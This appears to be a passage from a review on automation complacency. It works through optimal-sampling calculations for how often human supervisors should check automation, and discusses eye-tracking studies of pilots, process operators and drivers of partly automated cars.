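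The four terms also overlap. Eisma and colleagues note that a higher-bandwidth dial moves faster and is therefore more salient, and that people may assume a fast dial is important. Michael Fleetwood varied such influences in three experiments in 2005, with five participants each. He changed the number of points for catching a pointer out of bounds, made dials flash, and imposed a delay before participants could see a new dial. Each change affected how long people looked at the dials.

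For supervisory tasks, the hardest part of setting expectancy is deciding what counts as an event. If every fault in the 1993 simulation counts, all groups should give the gauges the same attention. If only automation failures count, the constant-high group should look less than the constant-low group. Counting only automation failures seems better for judging complacency, because the person doesn't have to act on a fault that the automation corrects.

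Even with that choice made, the prescriptive version gives only relative shares of attention. It can rank the gauges lower than the tracking window, but it does not give a number of looks per minute. Calculating that number requires using the failure rate and the costs directly.

### A worked example with costs

This illustrative calculation uses invented penalties and does not model any particular experiment. Automation failures start at unpredictable times, at an average rate of f per second, and each stays visible for T seconds. Missing a failure carries a penalty M, and each look carries a penalty c for what the other tasks lose while the eyes are away. Any look during a failure reveals it.

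Suppose first that the person looks at random moments, at an average rate of r per second. The chance that no look falls within a period of T seconds is exp(−rT), so the total cost is:

cost per second = c·r + f·M·exp(−rT)

More looks raise the first term and lower the second. The cost is lowest where one more look saves exactly what it costs, which happens when c = f·M·T·exp(−rT). Solving for r gives:

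best r = ln(fMT/c) / T

If fMT is no greater than c, the best rate is zero. Provided that failures are rare enough not to overlap, fT is the chance that a failure is in progress at any given moment, so the condition means that even the first look is expected to prevent no more loss than it causes. When fMT is greater than c, a person looking at the best rate misses a share c/(fMT) of failures.

Now suppose that the person looks exactly every g seconds. If g is no longer than T, at least one look falls within every failure, so the person misses none, and shortening g only adds unnecessary looks. If g is longer than T, the person misses a share (g − T)/g of the failures. As long as fMT is greater than c, the best g is exactly T, because lengthening it further loses more in misses than it saves in looks.

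With T = 10 seconds, M = 100c, and two or seven failures in 600 seconds, the results are:

| | 2 failures in 10 minutes | 7 failures in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best mean gap, random looks | 8.3 s | 4.1 s |
| Failures missed, random looks | 30% | 9% |
| Cost over 10 minutes, random looks | 132c | 207c |
| Best gap, regular looks | 10 s | 10 s |
| Failures missed, regular looks | 0% | 0% |
| Cost over 10 minutes, regular looks | 60c | 60c |
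| Cost over 10 minutes with no looks | 200c | 700c |

The second row illustrates Moray and Inagaki's point. With two failures in ten minutes, a person who looks at random moments and at the best possible rate still misses 30% of failures on average, and has about a 51% chance of missing at least one. The first row shows that people with the more reliable automation should look about half as often as the other group, so finding that they do would not be evidence of complacency.

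If people look at regular intervals, that difference disappears, and both groups should look every ten seconds. Bagheri and Jamieson's own model of the flight simulation, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, also gave an optimal strategy that did not depend on the automation's reliability. Whether reliability should affect looking therefore depends partly on how well people can time their looks. Real looks fall somewhere between perfectly regular and perfectly random. Someone who aims to look every ten seconds but sometimes has to finish a tracking correction first will sometimes look late and miss some failures. People also need time to respond. If pressing the right key takes two seconds, they must notice a ten-second fault within eight seconds, so the best regular gap is eight seconds.

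The assumed cost of a miss has a large effect on the answer:

| Cost of a miss | Best mean gap, 2 failures | Failures missed | Best mean gap, 7 failures | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 looks | never look | 100% | 8.0 s | 29% |
| 50 looks | 19.6 s | 60% | 5.7 s | 17% |
| 100 looks | 8.3 s | 30% | 4.1 s | 9% |
| 300 looks | 4.3 s | 10% | 2.8 s | 3% |
| 1,000 looks | 2.9 s | 3% | 2.1 s | 1% |

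If there are two failures and missing one is no worse than making 30 looks, the ideal monitor never checks the gauges and misses both. An observer who counted only misses would call this monitor grossly complacent. Looking at regular intervals would not change the result, because those looks are also worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 30 looks.

Even highly reliable automation can be worth monitoring. If a ten-second failure occurs once in 1,000 hours, looking is worthwhile only when a miss is more than 360,000 times as bad as the effort of one look. A scratched phone screen falls well short of that threshold, but a missed failure on an airliner near the ground probably far exceeds it. When the stakes are that high, the optimum can be a look every few seconds, even though most operators will never encounter the failure.

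Matching the optimum exactly may matter less than the three labels suggest. Suppose there are two failures and missing one is as bad as making 100 extra looks, so that the total loss is the number of looks plus 100 for each miss. Someone who looks half as often as the optimum misses 55% of failures instead of 30%, but their total loss is only 10% higher because they make fewer looks. Someone who looks twice as often misses only 9%, but their total loss is 23% higher. The person who is complacent by definition therefore does better overall than the sceptical one. With seven failures, however, looking half as often raises the total loss by 34%.

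When failures are hard to recognise, the best rate of looking can rise or fall. If each look has an independent chance q of revealing a failure, the best rate becomes ln(qfMT/c)/(qT). At q = 0.5, with a miss again worth 100 looks, the best mean gap with seven failures shortens from 4.1 to 2.8 seconds, because a person needs several looks to be reasonably sure of catching one. With two failures, it lengthens from 8.3 to 9.8 seconds, because each look is now worth less. With two failures and only an 18% chance of a look revealing one, it is best not to look at all. Someone who has learned that glances at a wavering pointer reveal little may sensibly give up on them.

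### Objections to an optimal standard

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey raise two objections to Moray and Inagaki's proposal. The first is that real displays rarely have a computable bandwidth. Senders built his dials from signals with known frequencies, but a cockpit mode display shows a label that stays the same for minutes and then changes instantly. A signal that jumps has no upper limit to its frequencies, so 2W would be infinite, while for an X-ray, which does not change at all, it would be zero.

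The objection rules out 2W as a general standard, but it does not affect the cost calculation, which depends on how often failures occur and how long they remain visible, not on bandwidth. An experimenter who schedules the failures knows both their rate and their duration. In real operations, the failure rate is harder to find. Very reliable automation may have failed only a few times, and an estimate based on two failures could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

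Their second objection is that sampling theory leaves out the penalties for misses and for looks. This is true of Senders's model, but Carbonell and Sheridan had both included penalties in theirs by 1970. Such models are still hard to apply because a researcher has to know how large each penalty is, and few experiments have told participants. The instructions in the 1993 study, for instance, did not specify how many seconds of poor tracking were equivalent to one missed fault, so the task had no single optimal rate of looking.

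Moray and Inagaki's definition still holds, because both objections concern only how to calculate the optimum. Anyone who calls a person complacent is claiming that it would have been better to look more often. This requires a view about what is lost by looking too rarely or too often, whether or not the researcher states it.

A researcher who cannot put a figure on the cost of a miss can still work backwards, as Sheridan and Rouse did. For random looks, rearranging the formula gives the cost that would make an observed rate optimal:

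M/c = exp(rT) / (fT)

With two ten-second failures in 600 seconds, a mean gap of five seconds between looks is optimal if missing a failure is as bad as making about 222 extra looks. A gap of 20 seconds is optimal if the figure is about 49 looks, and a gap of a minute if it is about 35. Because 49 and 35 are close, a small disagreement about how bad a miss is can change whether a person is judged eutactic or complacent. If the figure could reasonably be anything from 35 to 100 looks, the optimum could lie anywhere between one look a minute and one every eight seconds, and a person who looks every 20 seconds cannot fairly be called complacent. If everyone agrees that it is at least 1,000 looks, the longest defensible gap is about three seconds, and the same person is looking far too rarely.

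Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by setting the rewards and penalties themselves, as Fleetwood did when he awarded points for detections and imposed a delay on each new look. If participants know that a missed failure loses 100 points and a look loses one, and have had enough practice to learn how often failures occur, experimenters can calculate the best rate of looking from the design before recording any eye movements.

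## Comparing observed looking with a standard

Bagheri and Jamieson's replication did not compare observed looking with an optimal rate, but they attempted this the same year in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They calculated how someone in the flight simulation should divide their looks between the three tasks, then judged the gaze data from their own experiment against the result.

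### The sampling model

The model has three looking rates, in looks per second: x for the gauges, y for the tracking task and z for the fuel task. A person can look at only one task at a time, and Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each look takes a second, so x + y + z cannot exceed 1. They chose a full second because the participants were new to the simulation. An earlier estimate of the shortest practical look for experienced operators was half a second.

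Each task has a cost between 0 and 1. For the gauges, it is the share of automation failures that the person misses. For tracking, it is the share of time that the target spends outside its box, and for fuel, the share of time that the tanks are outside their limits. The person should choose the rates that minimise the sum:

total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z)

Each cost is 1 if the person never looks at the task and 0 if they look once a second. In between, it falls along an S-shaped curve, so a very low rate of looking is almost as bad as none, and beyond a certain rate, looking more often barely lowers the cost.

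Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study to find where each curve falls. Participants looked at one task at a time, at regular intervals set by a metronome, and the researchers measured performance at three rates of looking. They averaged five-minute sessions from five people for tracking, and four ten-minute blocks from each of three people for fuel. Fuel results varied widely at the same rate because they depended heavily on how each person used the pumps.

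The researchers then calculated the best rates for each level of reliability:

| Automation reliability | Gauges, looks per second | Tracking, looks per second | Fuel, looks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 0.232 | 0.651 | 0.117 |
| 56.25% | 0.228 | 0.654 | 0.118 |

At both levels, the ideal monitor looks at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel task every 8.5 seconds. These rates add up to one look per second because extra looks never raise any of the costs, so the ideal monitor uses all the time available. Real participants also had to look at the keyboard. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore treated the optimum as a reference for comparing strategies, not as a target for people to reach.

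### Why reliability made no difference

The two groups' optimal rates for looking at the gauges are almost identical, although one group had two failures to catch in ten minutes and the other had seven. Bagheri and Jamieson explained that failures occur at random and the display gives no warning of them. A person who looks at a given rate will therefore catch the same share of failures, whether there are two or seven.

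That is correct for this simulation, where every failure lasts ten seconds and looks the same. But it shows only that the same rate of looking gives the same detection rate. Whether both groups should aim for the same detection rate depends on how serious a miss is, and in the model the penalty is the share of failures missed. Missing both of two failures carries a penalty of 1, and so does missing all seven of seven. Each miss therefore adds 1/2 with the more reliable automation and 1/7 with the less reliable automation, so a miss is penalized 3.5 times as heavily when failures are rare.

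The formula for random looks in the previous section gives the same result under this scoring, because it uses the failure rate and the penalty for a miss only as a product. If failures become 3.5 times as rare and the penalty for each miss becomes 3.5 times as large, the product and the best rate of looking both stay the same.

If every missed failure instead does the same harm, equivalent to about 88 looks, the best mean gap between looks is 4.3 seconds with seven failures and 9.3 seconds with two. A participant with highly reliable automation who looks every eight seconds would then be looking slightly more often than necessary, whereas under Bagheri and Jamieson's scoring the same person looks only about half as often as they should.

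Perfectly regular looking can also remove the effect of reliability, as the earlier calculation showed. The model assumes regular looking, so its result depends on that assumption as well as on the scoring. But people who look at irregular intervals, and for whom each miss matters equally, should look less often when the automation is more reliable.

Bagheri and Jamieson recognised part of this problem. They noted that people with highly reliable automation "look for nothing" more often, and that the model penalises this only indirectly, through what the person might miss on the other tasks. At the optimal rate, a participant looks at the gauges about 140 times in ten minutes, which is 20 looks for each failure with the less reliable automation and 70 with the more reliable one. They cited Jerison and Wing's 1963 argument that detecting a signal rewards looking for it. People who rarely find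 anything may therefore look less.

The model also led them to question the experiment's premise. Someone who looked at the gauges at the optimal rate could catch almost all the faults without automation and still do well at tracking and fuel management. Automating the gauges therefore brought little benefit, and they suggested changing the simulation to make it a better test of monitoring.

### The constant-high group against the model

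When Bagheri and Jamieson entered each participant's looking rates into the model, the constant-high group had a significantly higher total cost than any other group. Total cost was significantly above the optimum in that group, the constant-low group and one of the two variable groups. In all four groups, participants tended to look at the tracking task less than the model's optimal rate and at the fuel task more.

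Total cost is a poor test for complacency because every departure from the best strategy raises it, including looking at the gauges too often. Random variation in people's strategies would also put a group's average cost above the minimum, even if the group's average looking rates were optimal.

The cost of the gauge task alone is more useful, because it is above the reference level only when a person looks at the gauges too seldom. On this measure, the constant-high group was significantly above the optimum, while the variable groups were not. By the model's standard, the constant-high group's monitoring was therefore complacent on average, in Moray's sense of the term. Bagheri and Jamieson accepted that the result could be read this way, since the other groups had shown that better performance was possible.

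The statistical evidence for a departure from the optimum is weaker than it appears. The test on the gauge task has 45 degrees of freedom, which implies 46 blocks of data, but those blocks came from six people. If every block from the same person were identical, the test statistic would fall from 4.11 to about 1.5, below the 2.57 needed for significance with six people. The right value lies between about 1.5 and 4.11, depending on how much each person's looking varied from block to block.

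Bagheri and Jamieson rejected the charge of complacency by pointing to how cost changed over time, as they had in the replication. The constant-high group's cost on the gauges rose during the first three blocks and then fell. By the eighth block, it was similar to the other groups' and approaching the optimum. The change in total cost across blocks was not significant (p = 0.09), and the test covered all four groups together.

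A later recovery does not rule out earlier complacency. If the model's optimum is right, the constant-high group is best described as complacent early in the experiment and much less so by the end.

### Why the question remained open

In their 2010 review, six years after the model appeared, Parasuraman and Manzey still treated the comparison of observed looking with an optimal strategy as yet to be done. The model's assumptions give good reasons to agree.

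The standard's most important assumption is that missing two ten-second faults is as bad as leaving the tracking target outside its box for ten minutes. Participants knew only that the three tasks were equally important, which they could reasonably have taken to mean that a minute of bad tracking mattered as much as a minute with an uncorrected fault. Over ten minutes, two missed faults leave a gauge wrong for only 20 seconds. Under that interpretation, the gauges deserve much less attention when the automation is reliable, and the constant-high group's long gaps between looks may have been appropriate.

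Bagheri and Jamieson also noted that regular looking is an unlikely strategy for the fuel task, since people would check the tanks more often as a level neared its limit. They thought a model like Carbonell's might have been better but much more complex. They acknowledged that they had tested the cost curves on a small sample and that their model ignored the extra looks people make to check whether a control adjustment worked.

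The best rates also depend on the assumption that each look takes one second. If a look takes half a second, a person can make twice as many, and the best rate for each task could rise. Because the S-shaped curves are nearly flat at high rates of looking, shifting some looks between tasks near the optimum would barely change the overall result. Many strategies may therefore be almost as good as the best one, so a gap somewhat longer than 4.3 seconds is weak evidence of neglect.

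### Counting the checks that a piece of advice requires

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin avoided much of this difficulty by studying a different kind of task. In their experiments, an automated aid diagnoses a fault and recommends a repair, and the person decides whether to accept it. The researchers know which readings a person must check to confirm each diagnosis, so they can measure the share that the person checked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this measure in 2008 and found that people who had experienced failures of the aid during training were less complacent afterwards.

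Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used this comparison with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, a red light came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each stayed visible for ten seconds. Clicks were recorded instead of eye movements, and only those between the alarm and the participant's decision counted.

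The students trained for about four hours and had to pass a test on finding faults manually. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. Half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session and half did not. The aid then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before making a critical mistake at the end.

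| | No earlier mistake by the aid | One earlier mistake by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of required readings checked, long sessions | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Participants who had seen an early mistake checked significantly more and were less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Longer experience with good advice had no significant effect on errors, and checking did not decline significantly over the four half-hour blocks. These results are evidence against complacency growing steadily with use, at least over two hours and among people told to check every time.

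The measure also shows which errors incomplete checking could explain. Of the 11 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one required reading and the other five had opened them all. If Reichenbach and colleagues had counted only the errors, they might have called all 11 complacent. In earlier experiments by the same group, between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and up to half of those had checked everything required.

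Experiencing one kind of automation failure may not improve checking in general. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 participants used an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Participants who experienced missed alarms during training were less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer faults than those who were only told that failures might occur. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly and followed wrong ones just as often. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments on whether such effects depend on how much of the task the aid does and how much experience people have with it.

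Required checks work well as a standard because the need to check clearly starts when the aid gives its diagnosis and ends when the person accepts or rejects it. The researcher can also work out logically which readings are required, without knowing how often the aid fails. For example, if two faults have the same symptoms except for one flow rate, the person has to look at that flow rate.

The average share of required readings that people open can still mislead. If confirming a diagnosis takes four readings, a person who opens three scores 75% but may have skipped the only one that could show the diagnosis was wrong. A group average of 92% could mean that everyone occasionally skips a reading, or that most people check everything while a few check very little. For measuring complacency, the share of diagnoses that a person checks completely is often more informative than the average share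 of readings.

Complete checking may not be optimal either. In the long session without an early mistake, the aid was wrong once in 21 diagnoses. Each repair took 60 seconds, so a wrong repair order meant at least another minute of manual control in normal operation. If that minute were the only loss, checking would save about three seconds per diagnosis on average, which is probably less time than it takes to open several readings. The participants still had good reason to check, because the experimenters had told them to and a wrong repair on a real spacecraft could be fatal. Those reasons justify the standard, but the gains and losses within the simulation alone might not.

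The approach is much harder to apply to continuous monitoring. A person watching gauges gets no signal that a check is due, and no decision marks the end of the check. The researcher has to decide how often a check is required, which is the original problem. The closest equivalent is to require at least one look in every ten-second period, because a failure lasts ten seconds, and then measure the share of periods that contain a look. But this standard assumes that every failure is worth catching, however much attention the looks take.

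### Comparisons with SEEV and other models

Few published studies calculate an optimum from the task and compare it with people's gaze as they supervise automation. Most recent eye-tracking studies lack this comparison. For example, the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in 2025 and the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues in 2026 both compared reading with and without AI marks, but neither calculated how much of the image a radiologist should search.

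The SEEV model could supply a standard for displays with several areas, provided that researchers set expectancy and value from the task before they look at the gaze data. The result depends heavily on how they combine the two. Suppose that the gauges and the tracking task deserve equal attention when a person monitors by hand and has 16 faults to catch. Automation then reduces the number to two, so expectancy for the gauges falls to an eighth, while everything else stays the same:

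| Way of combining expectancy and value | Gauges | Tracking | Gauges' share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, with each starting at 1 | 0.125 + 1 = 1.125 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 36% |
| Multiplying, with each starting at 1 | 0.125 × 1 = 0.125 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 11% |

A person who gives the gauges 20% of their attention is complacent by the first calculation and sceptical by the second. Multiplying is easier to justify as a standard, because an event's frequency times its importance is the expected loss from ignoring it. Adding them gives some attention to an area where nothing ever happens, as long as events there would be important.

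Researchers also need to compare the actual shares, not just report a correlation. If three areas should get 50%, 30% and 20% of a person's looks but get 65%, 25% and 10%, the correlation is above 0.99, even though the last area gets only half the looks it should. If that area is the automation, the correlation alone would not show the neglect that the study was meant to detect.

### Time limits for drivers

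Rules for partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible, specify how long the driver may look away. UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in 2024, requires the car to prompt the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of looking away. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, introduced tests in 2023 that treat a single look away of three seconds or more as a long distraction. The tests also count repeated shorter looks away that add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period.

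These limits are convenient for researchers because they are fixed in advance and do not depend on whether the driver misses anything. But a limit on looking away defines when a car should intervene and does not specify how often a driver should look. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second never reaches the five-second limit, but spends 90% of the time looking away. A limit on accumulated time looking away deals with this case, but still sets only a minimum.

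Staying within a limit also doesn't ensure that a driver will see hazards in time. Suppose a driver repeatedly looks away for just under five seconds, then at the road for one. If a hazard must be noticed within three seconds, the driver will notice it too late if it appears in the first two seconds of a look away, which make up a third of the cycle. At 100 km/h, the car travels almost 140 metres in five seconds.

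An optimal rate would change with speed, traffic, the road ahead and how often the automation fails there. A single limit has to cover a wide range of conditions and allow ordinary looks at mirrors and controls without constant warnings. A driver who looks away for four seconds on an empty, straight road may be closer to the optimum than one who looks away for two seconds beside a merging lorry, although only the first exceeds Euro NCAP's threshold. Breaking a limit is good evidence that a driver violated a safety rule, but it doesn't by itself show that the driver monitored less than the situation warranted.

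### What a decisive comparison must fix in advance

A researcher who chooses a standard after seeing the gaze data can make almost any group look complacent or not. The most important choices are the failure rate, how long a person has to respond, the penalties, what participants know, and how far from the optimum someone must be before the difference counts.

The failure rate should count only automation failures, and the time window has to leave time for the response. The researcher also has to state whether the optimum assumes looks at regular or irregular intervals, since this can determine whether reliability affects the optimum at all.

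Points, which Fleetwood used, are the simplest way to tell participants how much their errors matter, provided that the points cover poor tracking as well as missed failures. A pilot study can then measure how many tracking points participants lose each time they look at the gauges. Bagheri and Jamieson's metronome method would be useful here, as long as participants did all the tasks at once, because looking at the gauges lowers their score only if something else needs attention at that moment.

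How to interpret a departure from the optimum depends on what participants know about the automation's reliability. A person who has seen 20 correct diagnoses and no mistakes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. If the experimenter withholds the true failure rate, two people with the same experience can reasonably differ in how often they check the automation. Experimenters can either tell participants the true rate or ask for their estimates and calculate two optima, one for the true rate and one for the rate they believe. Like Sheridan and Rouse's method, the second approach helps to separate people who have the wrong information from people who divide their attention badly.

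The researcher also needs a tolerance, because losses change slowly near the optimum. With the assumptions used earlier (ten-second failures, random looks and a miss that costs as much as 100 looks), the range of mean gaps that keeps the total loss within 10% of the minimum is wide:

| | 2 failures in 10 minutes | 7 failures in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best mean gap | 8.3 s | 4.1 s |
| Mean gaps within 10% of the lowest loss | 5.1 to 16.5 s | 2.9 to 5.8 s |

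Someone who looks every ten seconds on average is within the tolerance if there are two failures, but complacent if there are seven. If researchers test only whether a group's average differs significantly from 8.3 seconds, then with enough participants they would classify a group that averaged nine seconds as complacent.

The recording has to be long enough to show whether a participant's looking rate falls inside the range. At one look every 16.5 seconds, a participant makes about 36 looks in ten minutes. If the looks are random, the measured rate could easily be a third too high or too low, so one ten-minute block is not enough to classify anyone near the limit. The researcher should also decide beforehand whether to judge each block or the whole session. Otherwise, a group that neglects the gauges for half an hour and then recovers could be judged either way.

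## Looking at a failure without noticing it

A person can look at the automation as often as any standard requires and still miss its failures. In the calculations so far, each look either reveals a failure or has a fixed chance of revealing one. If automation lowers that chance, people will catch fewer failures without looking any less, and their fixation rate won't show why.

To catch a failure, a supervisor has to look at it, notice that something is wrong and act in time. Leaving aside failures that people notice from the corner of the eye:

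share caught = share looked at × share of those noticed × share of those acted on

A fixation rate is evidence about only the first of these shares.

### Gauges laid over the tracking task

In 1997 Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people miss gauge failures only because they are looking elsewhere. The researchers moved the flight simulation's gauges from a separate window onto the tracking display, so that participants following the target were also looking at the gauges. Participants were still worse at detecting failures when automation handled the gauges than when they monitored them by hand.

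If people missed failures only because their eyes were on the tracking window, the overlay should have removed the difference. But this argument relies on the display to control where people looked, rather than on a count of fixations, and the display did so only roughly. Participants could still move their eyes from the target to a pointer a few degrees away, and people monitoring by hand may have done so more often. An eye tracker with one area of interest around the combined display would have recorded a dwell share close to 100% for both groups.

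Some participants may also have noticed a fault and waited. In the 1993 version of the task, the automation had four seconds to correct a fault, so anyone who saw a displaced pointer could reasonably wait that long and still have six seconds to respond. A person monitoring by hand had no reason to wait. If the 1997 version kept this timing, part of the difference in detection could come from participants expecting the automation to act.

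### Inattentional blindness and change blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something clearly visible because attention is on something else. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes an early experiment by Ulric Neisser, in which people watched a video of two teams and counted the passes. They counted accurately, but the vast majority did not notice a woman walk across the court with an umbrella. When Simons and Chabris replaced her with a gorilla in 1999, almost half the viewers missed it.

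People also miss things that matter to their work. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, had 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians monitor security camera footage. Afterwards, 66% did not report a conspicuous event in the area they had been attending to. The figure was 79% when the event was irrelevant to their task. If equal numbers of participants saw relevant and irrelevant events, about 53% did not report the relevant one.

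These figures probably overstate the problem for most laboratory studies of automation. The viewers had no reason to expect a gorilla, whereas participants in the flight simulation knew the automation would sometimes fail and what a failure looked like. The comparison is closer when automation fails once after working properly for a long time.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change, typically because a blink, an eye movement or an interruption hid the moment it happened. To detect the change afterwards, the person has to compare the display with their memory of it. This takes little memory with a gauge, because a pointer outside its normal position looks wrong regardless of where it was before. A change in a cockpit mode label is easier to miss because the new label looks as normal as the old one.

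Putting two sources of information in the same line of sight can make unexpected events harder to notice. A head-up display projects flight information over the pilot's view through the windscreen. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price found that pilots using one were more likely to miss an unexpected obstruction on the runway, but the researchers reported no significance tests. A 2000 meta-analysis by Fadden, Wickens and Ververs confirmed that pilots were worse at noticing such rare events with head-up displays, although the displays helped with most other tasks.

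Lisa Thomas and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of pilots who were using a synthetic vision display, which shows a computer-generated picture of the terrain ahead. In 2004 they reported that pilots missed unexpected events that they had fixated or could have seen. The two cases differ because a pilot who misses an event that was only in view may not have looked at it.

### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

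In one event that Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens staged in their study of Boeing 747-400 pilots, the autopilot was in a mode during the cruise that would not start the descent when it was due. Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was active in time, and that nine of the other 16 fixated the wrong mode but did nothing about it.

If the four successful pilots also looked at the mode, then 13 of the 20 looked and only four of those 13 acted. If the other seven had also looked, and had acted at the same rate, about six pilots would have corrected the mode instead of four. If everyone who looked had acted, 13 would have corrected it. Under these assumptions, getting pilots to look would have helped much less than getting them to act on what they saw.

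The nine pilots may not have registered the label, or they may have read it without knowing what it meant for the flight. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised, which fits both explanations. The researchers also asked pilots how each mode behaves, and the answers help distinguish the two explanations. A pilot who answers incorrectly needs better training on the autopilot, while one who answers correctly but did nothing probably did not register the label.

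Mumaw and Billman conclude from cases like this that a pilot's eyes can rest on a display while the pilot is thinking about a holiday or listening to a radio message. Even a pilot who pays attention may see what they expect rather than what is there. Mumaw and Billman cite Spanair flight 5022, which crashed after a visual check of the flaps before take-off failed to reveal that the setting was wrong.

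Mumaw and Billman still consider eye tracking useful. A pilot who never fixates a display is unlikely to know what it shows, although peripheral vision sometimes helps. A missing fixation is therefore better evidence of unawareness than a fixation is of awareness. Misplaced attention also remains a serious problem in aviation. They report that in all 18 accidents and incidents reviewed by an industry safety team, the crew's attention had shifted away from the flight path before the crew lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing.

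### Drivers who watched the road and hit the obstacle

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found a similar gap between looking and acting among drivers. In their study, 106 Volvo employees each supervised a self-driving car for 30 minutes as it followed another car around a test track. The lead car then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

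In the first experiment, with 30 drivers, the car braked by itself. In the other two, with 76 drivers in total, it did not react to the obstacle. These 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away too much, and more detailed instructions about the system's limits. Sixty of them were also told explicitly in training that the car did not detect objects on the road.

The drivers with reminders had their eyes on the car's path 93% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle.

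Looking away still mattered. The percentages published for the 60 drivers in the third experiment convert to these counts for the last five seconds:

| | Hit the obstacle | Avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Looked away at least once | 6 | 3 |
| Looked ahead throughout | 10 | 41 |

Two-thirds of the drivers who looked away hit the obstacle, compared with a fifth of those who kept looking ahead. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If looking away caused the extra crashes, keeping everyone's eyes on the road would have prevented about 4 of the 16 crashes, and the other 12 or so would still need another explanation.

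Some drivers said they had not noticed the obstacle, a bag 60 cm wide, until the lead car swerved, although they were looking towards it when it first came into view 14 seconds before they reached it. This is weak evidence of inattentional blindness, because these drivers may never have fixated the bag. It was roughly 200 to 270 metres away when it came into view and spanned less than 0.2° of visual angle, and the researchers classified gaze from video only as on or off the car's path.

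The obstacle was in plain sight after the lead car swerved, but some drivers still crashed. Their accounts suggest that they expected the automation to handle it. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they realised too late that they had to act. One recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". In the second experiment, two of the five who crashed said they had decided not to intervene.

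The drivers gave these accounts after the event, and people are often poor judges of why they did something. They also knew they were in a controlled test with a safety driver on board, and some thought hitting the target would probably not be dangerous. The experiments had no group driving by hand, so they do not show how many drivers would have hit the bag without automation.

In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants each do both of two tasks in a simulated town: drive by hand, and supervise a car that steered and controlled its own speed. They told participants that the automation could not detect or respond to hazards. The table gives the average time of the first relevant braking or steering action, measured from the moment the hazard developed. Negative times mean drivers acted before that moment.

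| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

In all three cases, drivers acted significantly later with automation, but the time of their first fixation on the hazard did not differ significantly. They may still have looked later with automation. For the pedestrian from the left after dark, the 95% confidence interval includes a delay in looking of up to about 0.6 seconds, though even that would not account for the whole delay in acting.

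Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the automation to respond, despite what they had been told. They also point out that the drivers had their hands off the wheel and needed time to take over. In Victor and colleagues' third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers with reminders to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without them, which gives some reason to doubt that hand position explains everything. But crash counts are too coarse to rule out a half-second delay.

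With automation, drivers were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked to the kerb and stopped. They may have been less wary, or they may have reacted more slowly and found that the pedestrian had already stopped.

### Should shallow looking count as complacency?

Moray's definition of complacency concerns only how often a person looks, so it is hard to apply to a driver who watches the road 93% of the time and then hits a rubbish bag. The word could still apply if monitoring includes thinking about what one sees, and there is a good case for this broader definition. A pilot who stares at the mode display while planning a holiday may have a normal fixation rate but is not monitoring the autopilot in any useful sense.

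But the broader definition can easily make claims of complacency impossible to disprove. Suppose a researcher attributes a miss to complacency if the person looked too seldom, and to a more mental kind of complacency if the person looked often enough. Every miss then counts as evidence of complacency, whatever the eye tracker recorded, which is the same circular reasoning that eye tracking was supposed to replace.

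Researchers who want to include shallow looking need to measure it separately and decide beforehand what result would count against it. For example, they could compare the share of fixated faults that the same people notice with and without automation. If the share is the same in both conditions, shallow looking does not explain why people catch fewer failures with automation.

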